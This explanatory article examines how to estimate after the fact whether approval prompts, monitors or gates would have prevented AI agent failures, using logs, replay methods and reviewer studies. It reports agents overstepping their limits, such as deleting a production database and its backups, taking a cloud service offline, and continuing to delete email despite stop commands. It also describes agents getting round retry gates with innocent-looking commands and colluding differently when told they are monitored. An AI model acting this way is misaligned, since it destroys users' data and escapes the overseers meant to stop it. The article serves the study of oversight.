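# Estimating after the fact whether human oversight would have prevented an AI agent's failures

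## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

An AI agent is a computer system, usually a language model connected to tools, that carries out a task by taking its own actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Human oversight means that a person, or a program acting for a person, can see what the agent is about to do and stop or change it. When an agent causes harm, people ask whether oversight would have prevented it. An operator may ask before tightening the rules, an insurer when pricing the risk, and a court when deciding who should pay.

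*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 reported incidents with deployed AI systems. In one of them, a coding agent working on a routine task in a test environment deleted the production database of the company PocketOS and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds. It used an access token that was meant for managing domain names but also allowed it to delete production data. Anyone who saw and understood the command could have refused it. Whether oversight would have prevented the damage also depends on whether the command would have reached a person in time, whether that person would have read it closely after a long run of harmless requests, and whether the agent would then have tried something else that did the same damage. None of this happened, so the answer has to be estimated.

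### What a log holds

An episode is one recorded run of an agent on one task, from first step to outcome. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record of an episode into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the instructions, tools and settings that the agent starts with. Execution is a loop in which the model produces text, often including its reasoning, the text triggers a tool call, and the result feeds into the next step. The outputs are what the agent delivers and the grade it gets. Kirgis and colleagues write about benchmark tests, where evaluators usually keep only pass or fail. They object that an agent that fails through a small syntax error then looks the same as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository.

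Logs from working products record less than this ideal. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes an event for every permission decision, with one field for accept or reject and another for the decision's source, such as a person at a prompt, a standing setting or an automated script. A rejected call leaves no result event, because nothing ran. The exported log omits the text of the user's request and the arguments of the agent's commands unless someone turns them on. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes much the same events for OpenAI's own coding agent, plus a record of the network connections that its policy allowed or blocked.

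An auditor can use a log like this to find out who approved which command and what the command did, but not what a reviewer would have decided about a command that nobody reviewed.

### The forms oversight takes

The most familiar form of human oversight is the approval prompt, where the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve or reject it. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default until August 2026. A person can also let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. In deferral, the agent hands a decision to a human instead of acting. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

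The remaining form replaces most of the human attention with a monitor, a program (usually another model) that scores each proposed action for risk. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitoring that flags anomalies and either halts the agent or escalates to a human. The gate attached to the monitor determines what happens after a high score. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a stopping gate, which ends the episode when it refuses an action, from a retry gate, which refuses the action but lets the agent continue.

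Real products mix these. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Claude Code's current default, a retry gate that falls back to an approval prompt. A classifier blocks risky calls, and the agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

### "With oversight" needs filling in

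So no one can yet answer the question "would oversight have prevented this?" In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh argue that the phrase "human in the loop" implies that putting a person into the workflow is enough for supervision. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they argue that a supervisor must also understand the system adequately, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and have the chance to step in on time.

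For the purpose of estimation, an oversight rule says when a human or a monitor looks at the agent's next action and what they may do about it. To pin a rule down one has to decide:

- what the overseer sees (the bare command, or also the task, the history and the state of the system);
- when they see it (before every action, before irreversible ones only, or after the fact);
- what they may do (refuse, end the episode, substitute another action, ask the agent a question);
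- how false alarms and delay count against the benefit.

People tend to forget the last item. A rule that blocks every action prevents every failure, but it also prevents any work from getting done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the effort of intervening, the losses caused by delay and the potential harm of an incorrect intervention among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible.

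*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives an example of a fully specified rule. In its benchmark, one model supervises another that does back-office work for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action (a refund, a cancellation, an e-mail, a stock adjustment or the final declaration that the task is complete), the supervisor receives the run so far and the pending action, but never the run's outcome. It may let the action go ahead or replace it with one other action, and it may intervene only once per run. Every intervention lowers the score by 5 percentage points, and if the run was going well, the score also includes the intervention's effect on the outcome. Someone who guards an irreplaceable database would probably set the penalty lower than 5 points, and someone whose agent makes thousands of small, reversible changes might set it higher. Changing the penalty can change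 whether the same supervisor scores better or worse than no supervisor.

### One outcome per episode

The question involves two rules. The logged rule is the one that was in force when the log was made, and the proposed rule is the one whose effect people want to know. In the simplest case, nobody reviewed an episode under the logged rule, but someone would have under the proposed rule.

Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Give each episode two numbers before anything happens. Y(1) is 1 if the episode would end in failure with review and 0 if it would not. Y(0) is the same for the episode without review. Let R be 1 if a review took place and 0 otherwise. The outcome in the log is then

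Y = R × Y(1) + (1 − R) × Y(0).

For a reviewed episode, the second term is zero and the log contains Y(1). For an unreviewed episode, the log contains Y(0). The other value is the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened in the same episode under the other rule, and logging cannot recover it. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to classifiers that pass some cases to a human expert. It refers to the difficulty by the name the statistician Paul Holland gave it in 1986, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

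When a classifier hands a medical image to a doctor, the hospital can often still compute what the classifier would have said, so it has both answers for that image. Agents mostly don't allow this, because their commands change the environment they run in. One can observe the outcome both with and without a deletion only if someone kept a copy of the environment from just before it.

Claims that oversight prevented a failure also depend on a counterfactual. Anthropic lists three incidents inside the company that its classifier "prevented". In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. The log records the block and the harmless outcome, but the leak has to be inferred. That inference is easy here because publishing the report would itself have been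 the leak. It would be much harder if the harm had depended on ten further steps.

Using this notation also assumes that an episode's two outcomes depend only on whether that episode is reviewed, not on what happens to other episodes. This assumption can fail when agents share a workspace or when reviewers get tired. A team that now reads 2,000 prompts will probably read each one less carefully if it has to read 10,000, and Y(1) under the proposed rule would then differ from Y(1) in the log.

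### A running example

Later sections reuse the following made-up numbers. A company runs a coding agent and has a log of 10,000 episodes. Each episode contains one high-stakes step, aimed at either production (the live systems that customers use) or staging (a copy used for testing). In some episodes, an approval prompt shows the pending command to an engineer, who may refuse it. After a refusal, the agent keeps working. In the other episodes, the command runs without review. A failure is an episode that ends in damage.

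| Target of the high-stakes step | Reviewed episodes | Failures | Unreviewed episodes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1,200 | 15 (1.25%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Staging | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 7,200 | 160 (2.2%) |
| All | 2,000 | 20 (1.0%) | 8,000 | 240 (3.0%) |

In the bottom row, 1.0% of reviewed episodes failed, compared with 3.0% of unreviewed ones. Review could remove more or less than the two thirds of failures one would infer from comparing these rates.

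The estimated benefit of review may be too low. Engineers reviewed 60% of the production steps but only 10% of the staging steps, and production steps are riskier, failing 10% of the time without review. The reviewed group therefore contained a far higher proportion of risky steps than the unreviewed group, yet it failed less often. The log records whether each step targeted production or staging, so an analyst can correct for this difference.

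The raw comparison may also overstate how much oversight helps. More careful teams might both switch on the approval prompt and write clearer instructions, so their episodes would fail less often even if nobody ever pressed "no". Or engineers in a hurry might turn the prompt off during outages, which might also be when the agent's commands do the most damage. The team's care and the outage are hidden confounders, which are factors missing from the log that influenced both whether someone intervened and how the episode ended.

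A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard way to describe the situation. At each step the world is in some true state, which includes facts such as whether a backup exists, what a token permits and whether there is an outage. An action moves the world to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent and the reviewer each get a different, incomplete view of the state, and the log records a third. A hidden confounder is a part of the state that influenced the reviewer, or the decision to have one, and that the log doesn't record.

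There is good reason to expect this in real deployments, because people oversee some tasks more closely than others. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions of experience the share was above 40%. An unreviewed episode is therefore more likely to involve a hard task, which raises the failure rate, and an experienced user, which lowers it.

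Raw comparisons still appear in practice. Among sessions flagged by its safety pipeline, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The pattern matches the bottom row of the table. Users mostly chose their own mode, perhaps based on the task. Also, if attempts that auto mode blocks still raise flags, they add sessions in which nothing bad happened to auto mode's denominator and lower its percentage. The gap may well be real, but the two percentages don't establish how much of it the mode caused.

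### Three different questions

People who ask whether oversight would have helped can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

An operator usually wants to know how the overall failure rate would change under a new rule. The logged rule produced 260 failures in 10,000 episodes, or 2.6%. If the proposed rule is to review every high-stakes step, the change is

P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y = 1),

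where the second term is the 2.6% and the first is unknown. A narrower proposal has a narrower effect. Reviewing every production step would touch only the 800 production episodes that ran without review, and those had 80 failures, so the overall rate could fall by at most 0.8 percentage points however good the reviewers are.

An auditor looking back at a period of lax supervision has a different group in mind, the episodes that ran unreviewed. The quantity is

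P(Y(1) = 1 | R = 0) − P(Y(0) = 1 | R = 0),

where the bar means "among episodes with". The log supplies the second term, 3.0%. The first is the failure rate those same 8,000 episodes would have had with review, and the 1.0% of the reviewed group can stand in for it only if the two groups are alike in everything else that matters. When the proposal is to review everything, the operator's number is the auditor's multiplied by the unreviewed share, here 0.8, because the episodes that already had a review would not change. If the raw comparison happened to be right, the auditor would report a fall of 2.0 points and the operator a fall of 1.6.

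A court, or the customer whose database is gone, asks about one failure. Would this episode have ended well with review? For a single case the honest form of the answer is a probability,

P(Y(1) = 0 | R = 0, Y(0) = 1),

which is the probability of necessity: the chance that a failure that occurred without oversight would not have occurred with it. The averages do not determine it, since a fall from 240 failures to 80 could mean that review averts 160 and causes none, or that it averts all 240 and causes 80 new ones. In a real dispute one would also condition on what the log has about the particular episode, such as the command and its target.

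### What has to go right for oversight to prevent a failure

It helps to break prevention into the steps it consists of. Take the failures that occurred without oversight. The proposed rule averts one of them if the harmful action reaches the overseer while it can still be stopped, if the overseer refuses it, and if no harm follows the refusal. So

prevention rate = P(reaches the overseer) × P(refused, given that it reached them) × P(no harm, given the refusal).

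The middle factor, the catch rate, is the share of harmful actions shown to an overseer that the overseer refuses. It is the easiest of the three to measure, and people often quote it as if it were the prevention rate. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 90% of harmful actions reach the overseer, the overseer refuses 60% of those, and 80% of the refusals end without harm. The prevention rate is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%, so the rule would have averted about 104 of the 240 unreviewed failures in the example.

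Each factor has failed in real incidents. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which an engineer had assigned to fix a bug, inherited that engineer's elevated access, so its action never reached the second person who normally had to sign off on production changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The same factor failed at PocketOS, where nine seconds would have been too short for an overseer who could only interrupt. Wang and colleagues classed 60 of their 695 incidents as failures that were visible but left no meaningful chance to stop them, and in 54 of those 60 the agent was working with high autonomy.

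A reviewer's power to refuse an action does not help when the action looks fine. An agent of the app-building company Lovable wrote an access check that blocked the people it should have admitted and admitted the rest. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw. A reviewer reading the code might have approved it too. Even when a command was plainly dangerous, paid testers in a controlled experiment by Anthropic refused it only 13.6% of the time.

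Discussions of oversight most often leave out the last factor. An alignment director at Meta saw an agent built on the OpenClaw software start to delete her e-mail in bulk. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. The type of gate also matters. A stopping gate that works prevents any later harm from the episode, but it leaves the task unfinished and doesn't undo damage done before the stop. A retry gate leaves the agent free to achieve the same result with a command that looks more innocent.

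Wang and colleagues' counts cannot be used to set values for the three factors, because the counts cover only what the press and two public databases reported, and one incident may fall into several classes.

The product also omits failures that oversight causes, for instance when a reviewer wrongly refuses a repair and the system stays broken. An operator who wants the change in the overall failure rate has to subtract these from the failures averted. The product is also valid only if the agent would have proposed the same action with a reviewer in place. Zhao and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, calling it no anticipation, and note that announcing the gate in the agent's instructions is enough to violate it. An agent that knows about the reviewer may never propose the deletion, or may propose it in a form that is harder to recognise. In both cases, factors measured on the old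 log no longer describe the agent.

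## Reading what the log already settles

Some episodes would have gone the same way under a different oversight rule. Suppose a company wants to add a gate that blocks commands with high risk scores, and every command in a certain episode scored low. The gate would have let them all through, so the outcome would have been the same as the logged one. Zhao and colleagues build a method called replay on this observation. The analyst runs the proposed rule on the recorded inputs, without running the agent again.

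### Replay up to the first deviation

The analyst goes through the episode step by step, giving the proposed rule the same input the logged rule had, namely the agent's proposed action, the monitor's score and any random seed. As long as both rules give the same answer, the episode unfolds as logged. The first step where their answers differ is the first deviation. The proposed rule would have cut off or changed everything logged after that step.

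Each episode then falls into one of three cases:

- **agree**: the two rules never differ;
- **stop**: at the first deviation, the proposed rule ends the episode;
- **continue**: at the first deviation, the proposed rule does something else, as a retry gate would, and the agent goes on along a path that the log doesn't contain.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up episode of four steps, numbered from 0, with monitor scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The logged gate let every step run. A stopping gate with a threshold of 0.94 would let steps 0 and 1 run as logged, then end the episode before the command at step 2 executes.

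Suppose the log also has a flag showing that the episode caused harm. The gate would have prevented the harm if it happened at step 3, but would have come too late if it happened at step 1. With only one flag for the whole episode, the record is the same in both cases. Collecting more episodes doesn't help, because a thousand episodes with these scores and this flag are compatible with the gate preventing all of the harm or none of it. This is a concrete drawback of pass-or-fail records, which Kirgis and colleagues object to on other grounds.

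Even the timing would not be enough for a retry gate, because the agent would continue after the refusal at step 2. The logged gate never refused anything, so the log doesn't show how the agent would respond to a refusal.

### Where each part of the answer comes from

Let Y be the logged outcome as before, with 1 for harm, and let Y′ be the outcome of the same episode under the proposed rule. The probability of harm under the proposed rule is a sum over the three cases:

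P(Y′ = 1) = P(agree, Y = 1) + P(stop, harm before the stop) + P(continue, Y′ = 1).

The analyst can calculate the "agree" term from the log alone by dividing the number of agreeing episodes with harm by the number of all episodes. The "stop" term also requires a decision about what happens after a stop, because a log can't show this if the gate never stopped anything. Zhao and colleagues call this decision the declared stop value. In their tests, a stop counts as a failed task, keeps the harm and cost from before the stop, and adds no later harm. The "continue" term requires more information or assumptions, such as similar cases elsewhere in the log, reruns from saved states, or worst-case bounds.

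In the running example, suppose the company proposes to end any episode in which an unreviewed command targets production. This rule would not change the 2,000 reviewed episodes or the 7,200 unreviewed staging episodes, which contain 20 + 160 = 180 failures. It would stop the other 800 episodes. If the log shows that all 80 of their failures came from the production command or something after it, the rule leaves 180 failures in 10,000 episodes, or 1.8%, counting a stopped episode as unfinished but undamaged. If the log doesn't record when the damage occurred, the rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 2.6%. With a retry gate, the agent would keep working in all 800 episodes, and the range would widen to 1.8%–9.8% because, as far as the log shows, every one of them could end in damage.

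### The assumptions behind replay

Replay needs a rule that always gives the same answer to the same input. A monitor can meet this condition. When Zhao and colleagues recomputed 3,589 monitor scores from one of their logs, every score matched. Because an engineer at an approval prompt does not meet the condition, replay can show which commands the engineer would have seen, but the engineer's answers have to come from another source.

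The method also assumes that everything else stays the same when the gate is installed, including the model, the tools, the users, the sampling settings and the parts of the environment that the log doesn't record. If a provider updates a model but keeps its name, this assumption fails without the company noticing. A server that processes requests in batches can also break it, because the same input may produce a different output depending on what else is in the batch.

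The no-anticipation assumption from the previous section applies here too, for every step before the first deviation.

Finally, someone has to declare the stop value, and no one can confirm it from the log. For many tasks, "no harm after the stop" is a reasonable value. It may be wrong for an agent halfway through moving a database, because stopping could leave both copies unusable. Harm could also follow if the stopped task goes to a person in a hurry, or back to the agent with the gate switched off.

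### Why a stricter rule is easier to judge than a looser one

Every episode a stopping rule can produce is the beginning of an episode that a more permissive rule would produce. Goel, Dann and Brunskill (2017), in *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains*, use this to find good stopping rules from little data. One of their examples is deciding when to buy an airline ticket. A complete price history up to the departure date contains the price one would have paid on any day, so a single history can be used to test every possible buying rule. They tried 500 randomly drawn rules on about 1,000 price histories and kept the best rule. On later flights from New York to Minneapolis, tickets bought using a simple rule chosen this way cost $355 on average, compared with $380 for buying at once and $631 for waiting until departure.

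They also work out how many complete histories are enough to estimate every rule in a class to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

n = O((V/ε)² × (d log H + log(1/δ))).

Here V is the largest possible return, H is the maximum number of steps, and d measures how varied the class of rules is. H enters only through its logarithm, so going from 10 steps to 100 doubles that part of the requirement. The growth is slow because a rule that can only stop has just 15 places to do so in a 15-step run, whereas choosing between two options at every step gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences. The ticket problem is easier than the agent problem in one respect, because the buyer knows the price of stopping, while an agent's operator has to declare a penalty for it.

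Replay cannot show what would happen under a looser gate than the one used during logging. If a strict gate ended an episode at step 2, the log has no record of the step 3 that a looser gate would have allowed. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme case of a gate that blocks every proposal. If a proposal does damage when the agent is acting on outdated information, and the log doesn't record whether the information was outdated, the log looks the same whether 10% or 90% of the proposals would have done damage. A company that logs under a permissive gate can later judge stricter stopping gates by replay, but the harm in its log actually happened, so Zhao and colleagues recommend the most permissive gate that is still safe.

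The idea behind replay comes from earlier work in medical statistics. *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (Robins, 1986) introduced what statisticians now call the g-formula. It predicts outcomes under a treatment rule by multiplying the observed probabilities of each new development given the history so far, and replacing every treatment decision with the one the rule prescribes. The "agree" and "stop" terms are the part of this formula that covers histories in which the patient, or the agent, has followed the new rule.

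Epidemiologists often apply the same idea by censoring at deviation, which means following each patient under a rule only until their treatment departs from it. *When to Start Treatment?* (Cain, Robins and colleagues, 2010) used French hospital records to compare rules for starting HIV treatment once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells first drops below a threshold, with thresholds from 200 to 500 in steps of 10. A patient who stays untreated after their count falls to 340 has departed from the rule "start at once below 350" but still counts towards "start at once below 300". *Evaluating epoetin dosing strategies using observational longitudinal data* (2015) describes this as cloning, because one patient contributes data to every rule their treatment has followed so far.

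In medicine, the patients who drop out of a comparison may be sicker than those who remain, and the analyst has to correct for that. A stopping gate needs no such correction, because the declared value replaces the missing outcome and no episode drops out. Discarding the episodes where the gate deviates from the log would be a mistake. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) does this with news recommendations, keeping only the logged events where the new rule picks the same article as the old one. That is sound when the logged rule picks at random. In an agent log without such randomness, it would leave the analyst with the episodes that had low risk scores, where a gate matters least.

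### How well replay predicts a stopping gate

Zhao and colleagues tested replay mainly in ControlArena, a test environment from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, where an agent works on command-line tasks in a sealed-off computer. The agent ran on an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters and was not trying to evade oversight. Harm meant executing a command that broke any of four rules. The rules forbade accessing the network, changing files outside two folders, running destructive commands outside those folders, and gaining extra privileges.

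From 1,000 logged episodes, replay predicted that a stopping gate with a threshold of 0.94 would leave a harm probability of 0.039. In 1,000 live episodes with the gate, the harm probability was 0.030. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.025 to 0.007, lies within the margin of 0.03 that the researchers had set in advance, but that margin is nearly as large as the harm probability itself. In a simulated airline booking service, replay predicted 555 harmful episodes out of 1,200, and the live gate had 554. The gate lowered the harm probability by only about 0.05 in that test, so a margin of 0.03 is again loose, as the researchers point out. These comparisons are best read as a check that the software and the assumptions work, since the agent has no chance to react to a hidden stopping gate.

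The stop value deserves more suspicion. In the 1,000-episode log, 372 episodes stopped before any harm. If a stopped task went on to cause harm with probability p, perhaps because someone finished it by hand, the predicted harm would be

0.039 + 0.372p.

It would stay below a target of 0.10 only if p were below about 0.16. Zhao and colleagues did not test this part. The gate also interrupted more than a third of all episodes. The interruptions did little harm in this setting, where the agent failed 87% of its tasks in a similar log, but few companies would accept that many with a useful agent.

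The timing problem from the four-step example mattered in practice. Zhao and colleagues replayed a separate log of 300 episodes using step-by-step harm records and found 12 that would have been harmful under the gate. They could therefore certify, with 95% confidence, a harm probability of at most 0.064. Without the timing, they had to assume that every harm came before the stop, which raised the count to 37 and the upper bound to 0.159 for the same gate and episodes. In the airline setting, they recovered the timing afterwards for all 1,200 episodes by running the harm checker over the logged calls.

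### Retry gates

Many real guardrails let the agent continue after flagging a problem. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes one that checks each tool call before it runs and can return feedback, such as a note about a missing parameter. The agent then revises its plan and tries again. If it reaches a set limit on retries, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and alerts a human.

For such designs, replay can count the calls a guardrail would have caught but can't show what would have happened next. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard on simulated customer-service tasks, checking each call against a policy written in the proof language Lean. Replaying the unguarded episodes found at least 33 forbidden calls in 28 episodes. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard. In live runs with the guard, they completed 70.9% when refusals included feedback and 68.9% when the guard simply denied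 the call. Only the drop with bare denials was statistically significant. Logs of the unguarded agent could not have shown that the wording of a refusal affects task completion.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much uncertainty this leaves. They logged 7,200 episodes of a stronger, 27-billion-parameter agent under a gate that let everything run, and considered two retry gates. Gate 1 would block at least once in 14% of episodes, and the stricter gate 2 in 41%. The table compares what one can learn from the log with the probability of harm in live runs.

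| Probability of harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range that the log allows | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| Treating every refusal as a stop | 0.2445 | 0.1002 |
| Ignoring the gate | 0.3445 | 0.3445 |
| Deleting blocked calls and keeping the rest of the episode | 0.3108 | 0.1904 |
| Live runs | 0.288 | 0.165 |

The low end of each range assumes that the agent gives up after a refusal, and the high end assumes that it breaks a rule whenever it has a step left after a refusal. The log doesn't rule out either case. For gate 2, the high end exceeds the harm without any gate.

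The shortcuts in the middle rows each replace this range with a single number, and each number missed the live result by more than the comparison's margin of 0.015. Such errors can reverse decisions under the test's approval rule, which required a harm probability of at most 0.25 and task success of at least 0.37. Taken at face value, the estimates from treating refusals as stops would approve gate 1 and reject gate 2, but the live runs led to the opposite decision on both. The ranges from the log alone are not enough to decide on either gate, so Zhao and colleagues had to rerun the blocked episodes from saved states.

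### Long episodes and new models

Each extra step gives the proposed rule another chance to depart from the log. If the chance of a first departure is at least η at each of k steps, the share of episodes in which the rule matches the log throughout is at most (1 − η)ᵏ. With a 2% chance per step, that share is at most about 45% after 40 steps.

In a log of 600 episodes with up to 40 steps, the share agreeing with a retry gate fell from 0.77 after one step to 0.57 after forty, and the range for harm widened from 0.018–0.030 to 0.043–0.473. But the estimate for a stopping gate stayed at 0.043 from 15 steps on, or 0.067 if every episode with an unknown outcome counts as harmful.

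Replacing the model harms replay much more than lengthening the task does. When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged episodes with the logged inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced all of them in full and a new model reproduced none. The original model reproduced only 2 when it ran with different low-level computing routines. A company that tightens its gate and upgrades its agent at the same time therefore can't use replay to predict the result, even with a good log.

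### Announcing the gate

Zhao and colleagues tested the no-anticipation assumption by running the same 400 combinations of task and random seed twice, once with a stopping gate that the agent's instructions didn't mention and once with a gate that they did mention. The unannounced gate stopped 153 episodes, about as many as replay predicted. The announced gate stopped 181, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 12.0). Harm occurred in 10 episodes under each gate.

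The agent triggered the gate more often when the prompt announced it. The experiment can't show why, because it doesn't separate a reaction to oversight from a reaction to any change in the prompt's wording. Even so, replay from a log recorded without the announcement would have underestimated how often the announced gate interrupts work.

The direction of such effects is hard to guess in other settings too. In an experiment reported in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents that their behaviour, their thoughts or both would be monitored generally made collusion between them slightly less severe. But when the prompt encouraged collusion only implicitly, agents told that their thoughts would be monitored colluded significantly more.

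If a company leaves a stopping gate out of the agent's instructions, the agent has no chance to learn about it, because the gate's first action ends the episode. With a retry gate, the agent learns about it at the first refusal. Replaying the steps before that refusal is still valid, but the agent's response to learning about the gate is part of the "continue" term, which can't be estimated from the log.

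## Estimating whether the reviewer would have stopped the action

Once replay has shown which commands a reviewer would have seen, investigators have to estimate how often that reviewer would have refused the harmful ones. Measured catch rates range from about 5% to about 80%, depending on the action and the conditions of review, so investigators can't simply assume that any competent engineer would have refused a command to delete a production database.

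### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a controlled experiment on manual approval alongside its August 2026 announcement of auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

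The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
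| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier still missed 11%. The table suggests that people would have caught few of these. They refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. A reviewer reading everything the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to a real incident. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. On the other hand, the vendor swapped in commands unrelated to the task, which may have made them easier to notice than a harmful command that the agent had spent ten steps leading up to. Anthropic sells the product that did well, and it gives catch rates without matching false-alarm rates, which are needed because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. It still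 advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a very different figure. In its experiment, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions and had to allow or deny each one. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. The blocking rate for overreaching actions ranged from 12% for a phone call to the airport to 79% for a public post saying that the user was travelling.

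Yan's participants had little to do except read the requests, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were overreach. Some participants may have approved the airport call because they didn't mind it. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, but an analyst who uses a catch rate from one has to determine which experiment the actual review resembled.

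### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Companies have far more data from ordinary approvals than from experiments. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. It interprets this difference as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. That may be right, but plans also give users more to disagree with, and most commands are probably harmless.

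The 97% says almost nothing about the catch rate. Let π be the share of prompts that show a harmful action, c the catch rate, and f the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. Then

refusal rate = πc + (1 − π)f.

If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the refusal rates of a reviewer who catches every harmful prompt and one who catches none differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so a refusal rate of 3% could come from either.

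Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026 found that more experienced users use automatic approval more often and also interrupt more often. This suggests that users move from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in, although some may just be changing a default they never liked. For users who watch and step in, the relevant catch rate is the probability that they notice the harmful action and press stop before it finishes. An interruption rate doesn't measure this probability, because people mostly interrupt for other reasons. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% gave a misunderstood task or a wrong direction as a reason for intervening, and 34% gave a risky or destructive command.

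The same survey weakens the argument that a particular reviewer would have caught the action because they are generally careful. Of all respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secrets, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so, which was not significantly lower than among the rest. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code did review several dangerous types of action more closely. The percentages are rough because volunteers reported their own behavior, but they don't support assuming a higher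 catch rate for a reviewer just because that person is experienced or worried.

Some harmful actions never reach a reviewer, which lowers the first factor of the prevention rate rather than the catch rate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. An analyst needs to separate these cases because a better prompt would not help someone who has switched prompts off.

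### Why the amount of review matters

In the tester experiment, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the decline may reflect which people reached the later prompts, because someone who approves everything quickly will get to the fiftieth prompt sooner. But the decline also fits the accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), where software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they are short of time.

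Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this decline with a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional review until reliability reaches 20%. In a simulation with 125 actions and C = 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores let 42% through. As Turan says, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. It doesn't show how fast real people tire, and the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is hard to reconcile with the testers' 17%.

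The testers' figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose reviewers catch 17% of harmful actions when they see few prompts and 5% when they see every prompt. Selective review then prevents more harm than reviewing every prompt if the monitor selects more than about 29% (0.05/0.17) of the harmful actions, which even a mediocre monitor might do.

Reviewing more actions also makes harmful ones a smaller share of what the reviewer sees, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. Passi and Singh note that a highly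 reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent.

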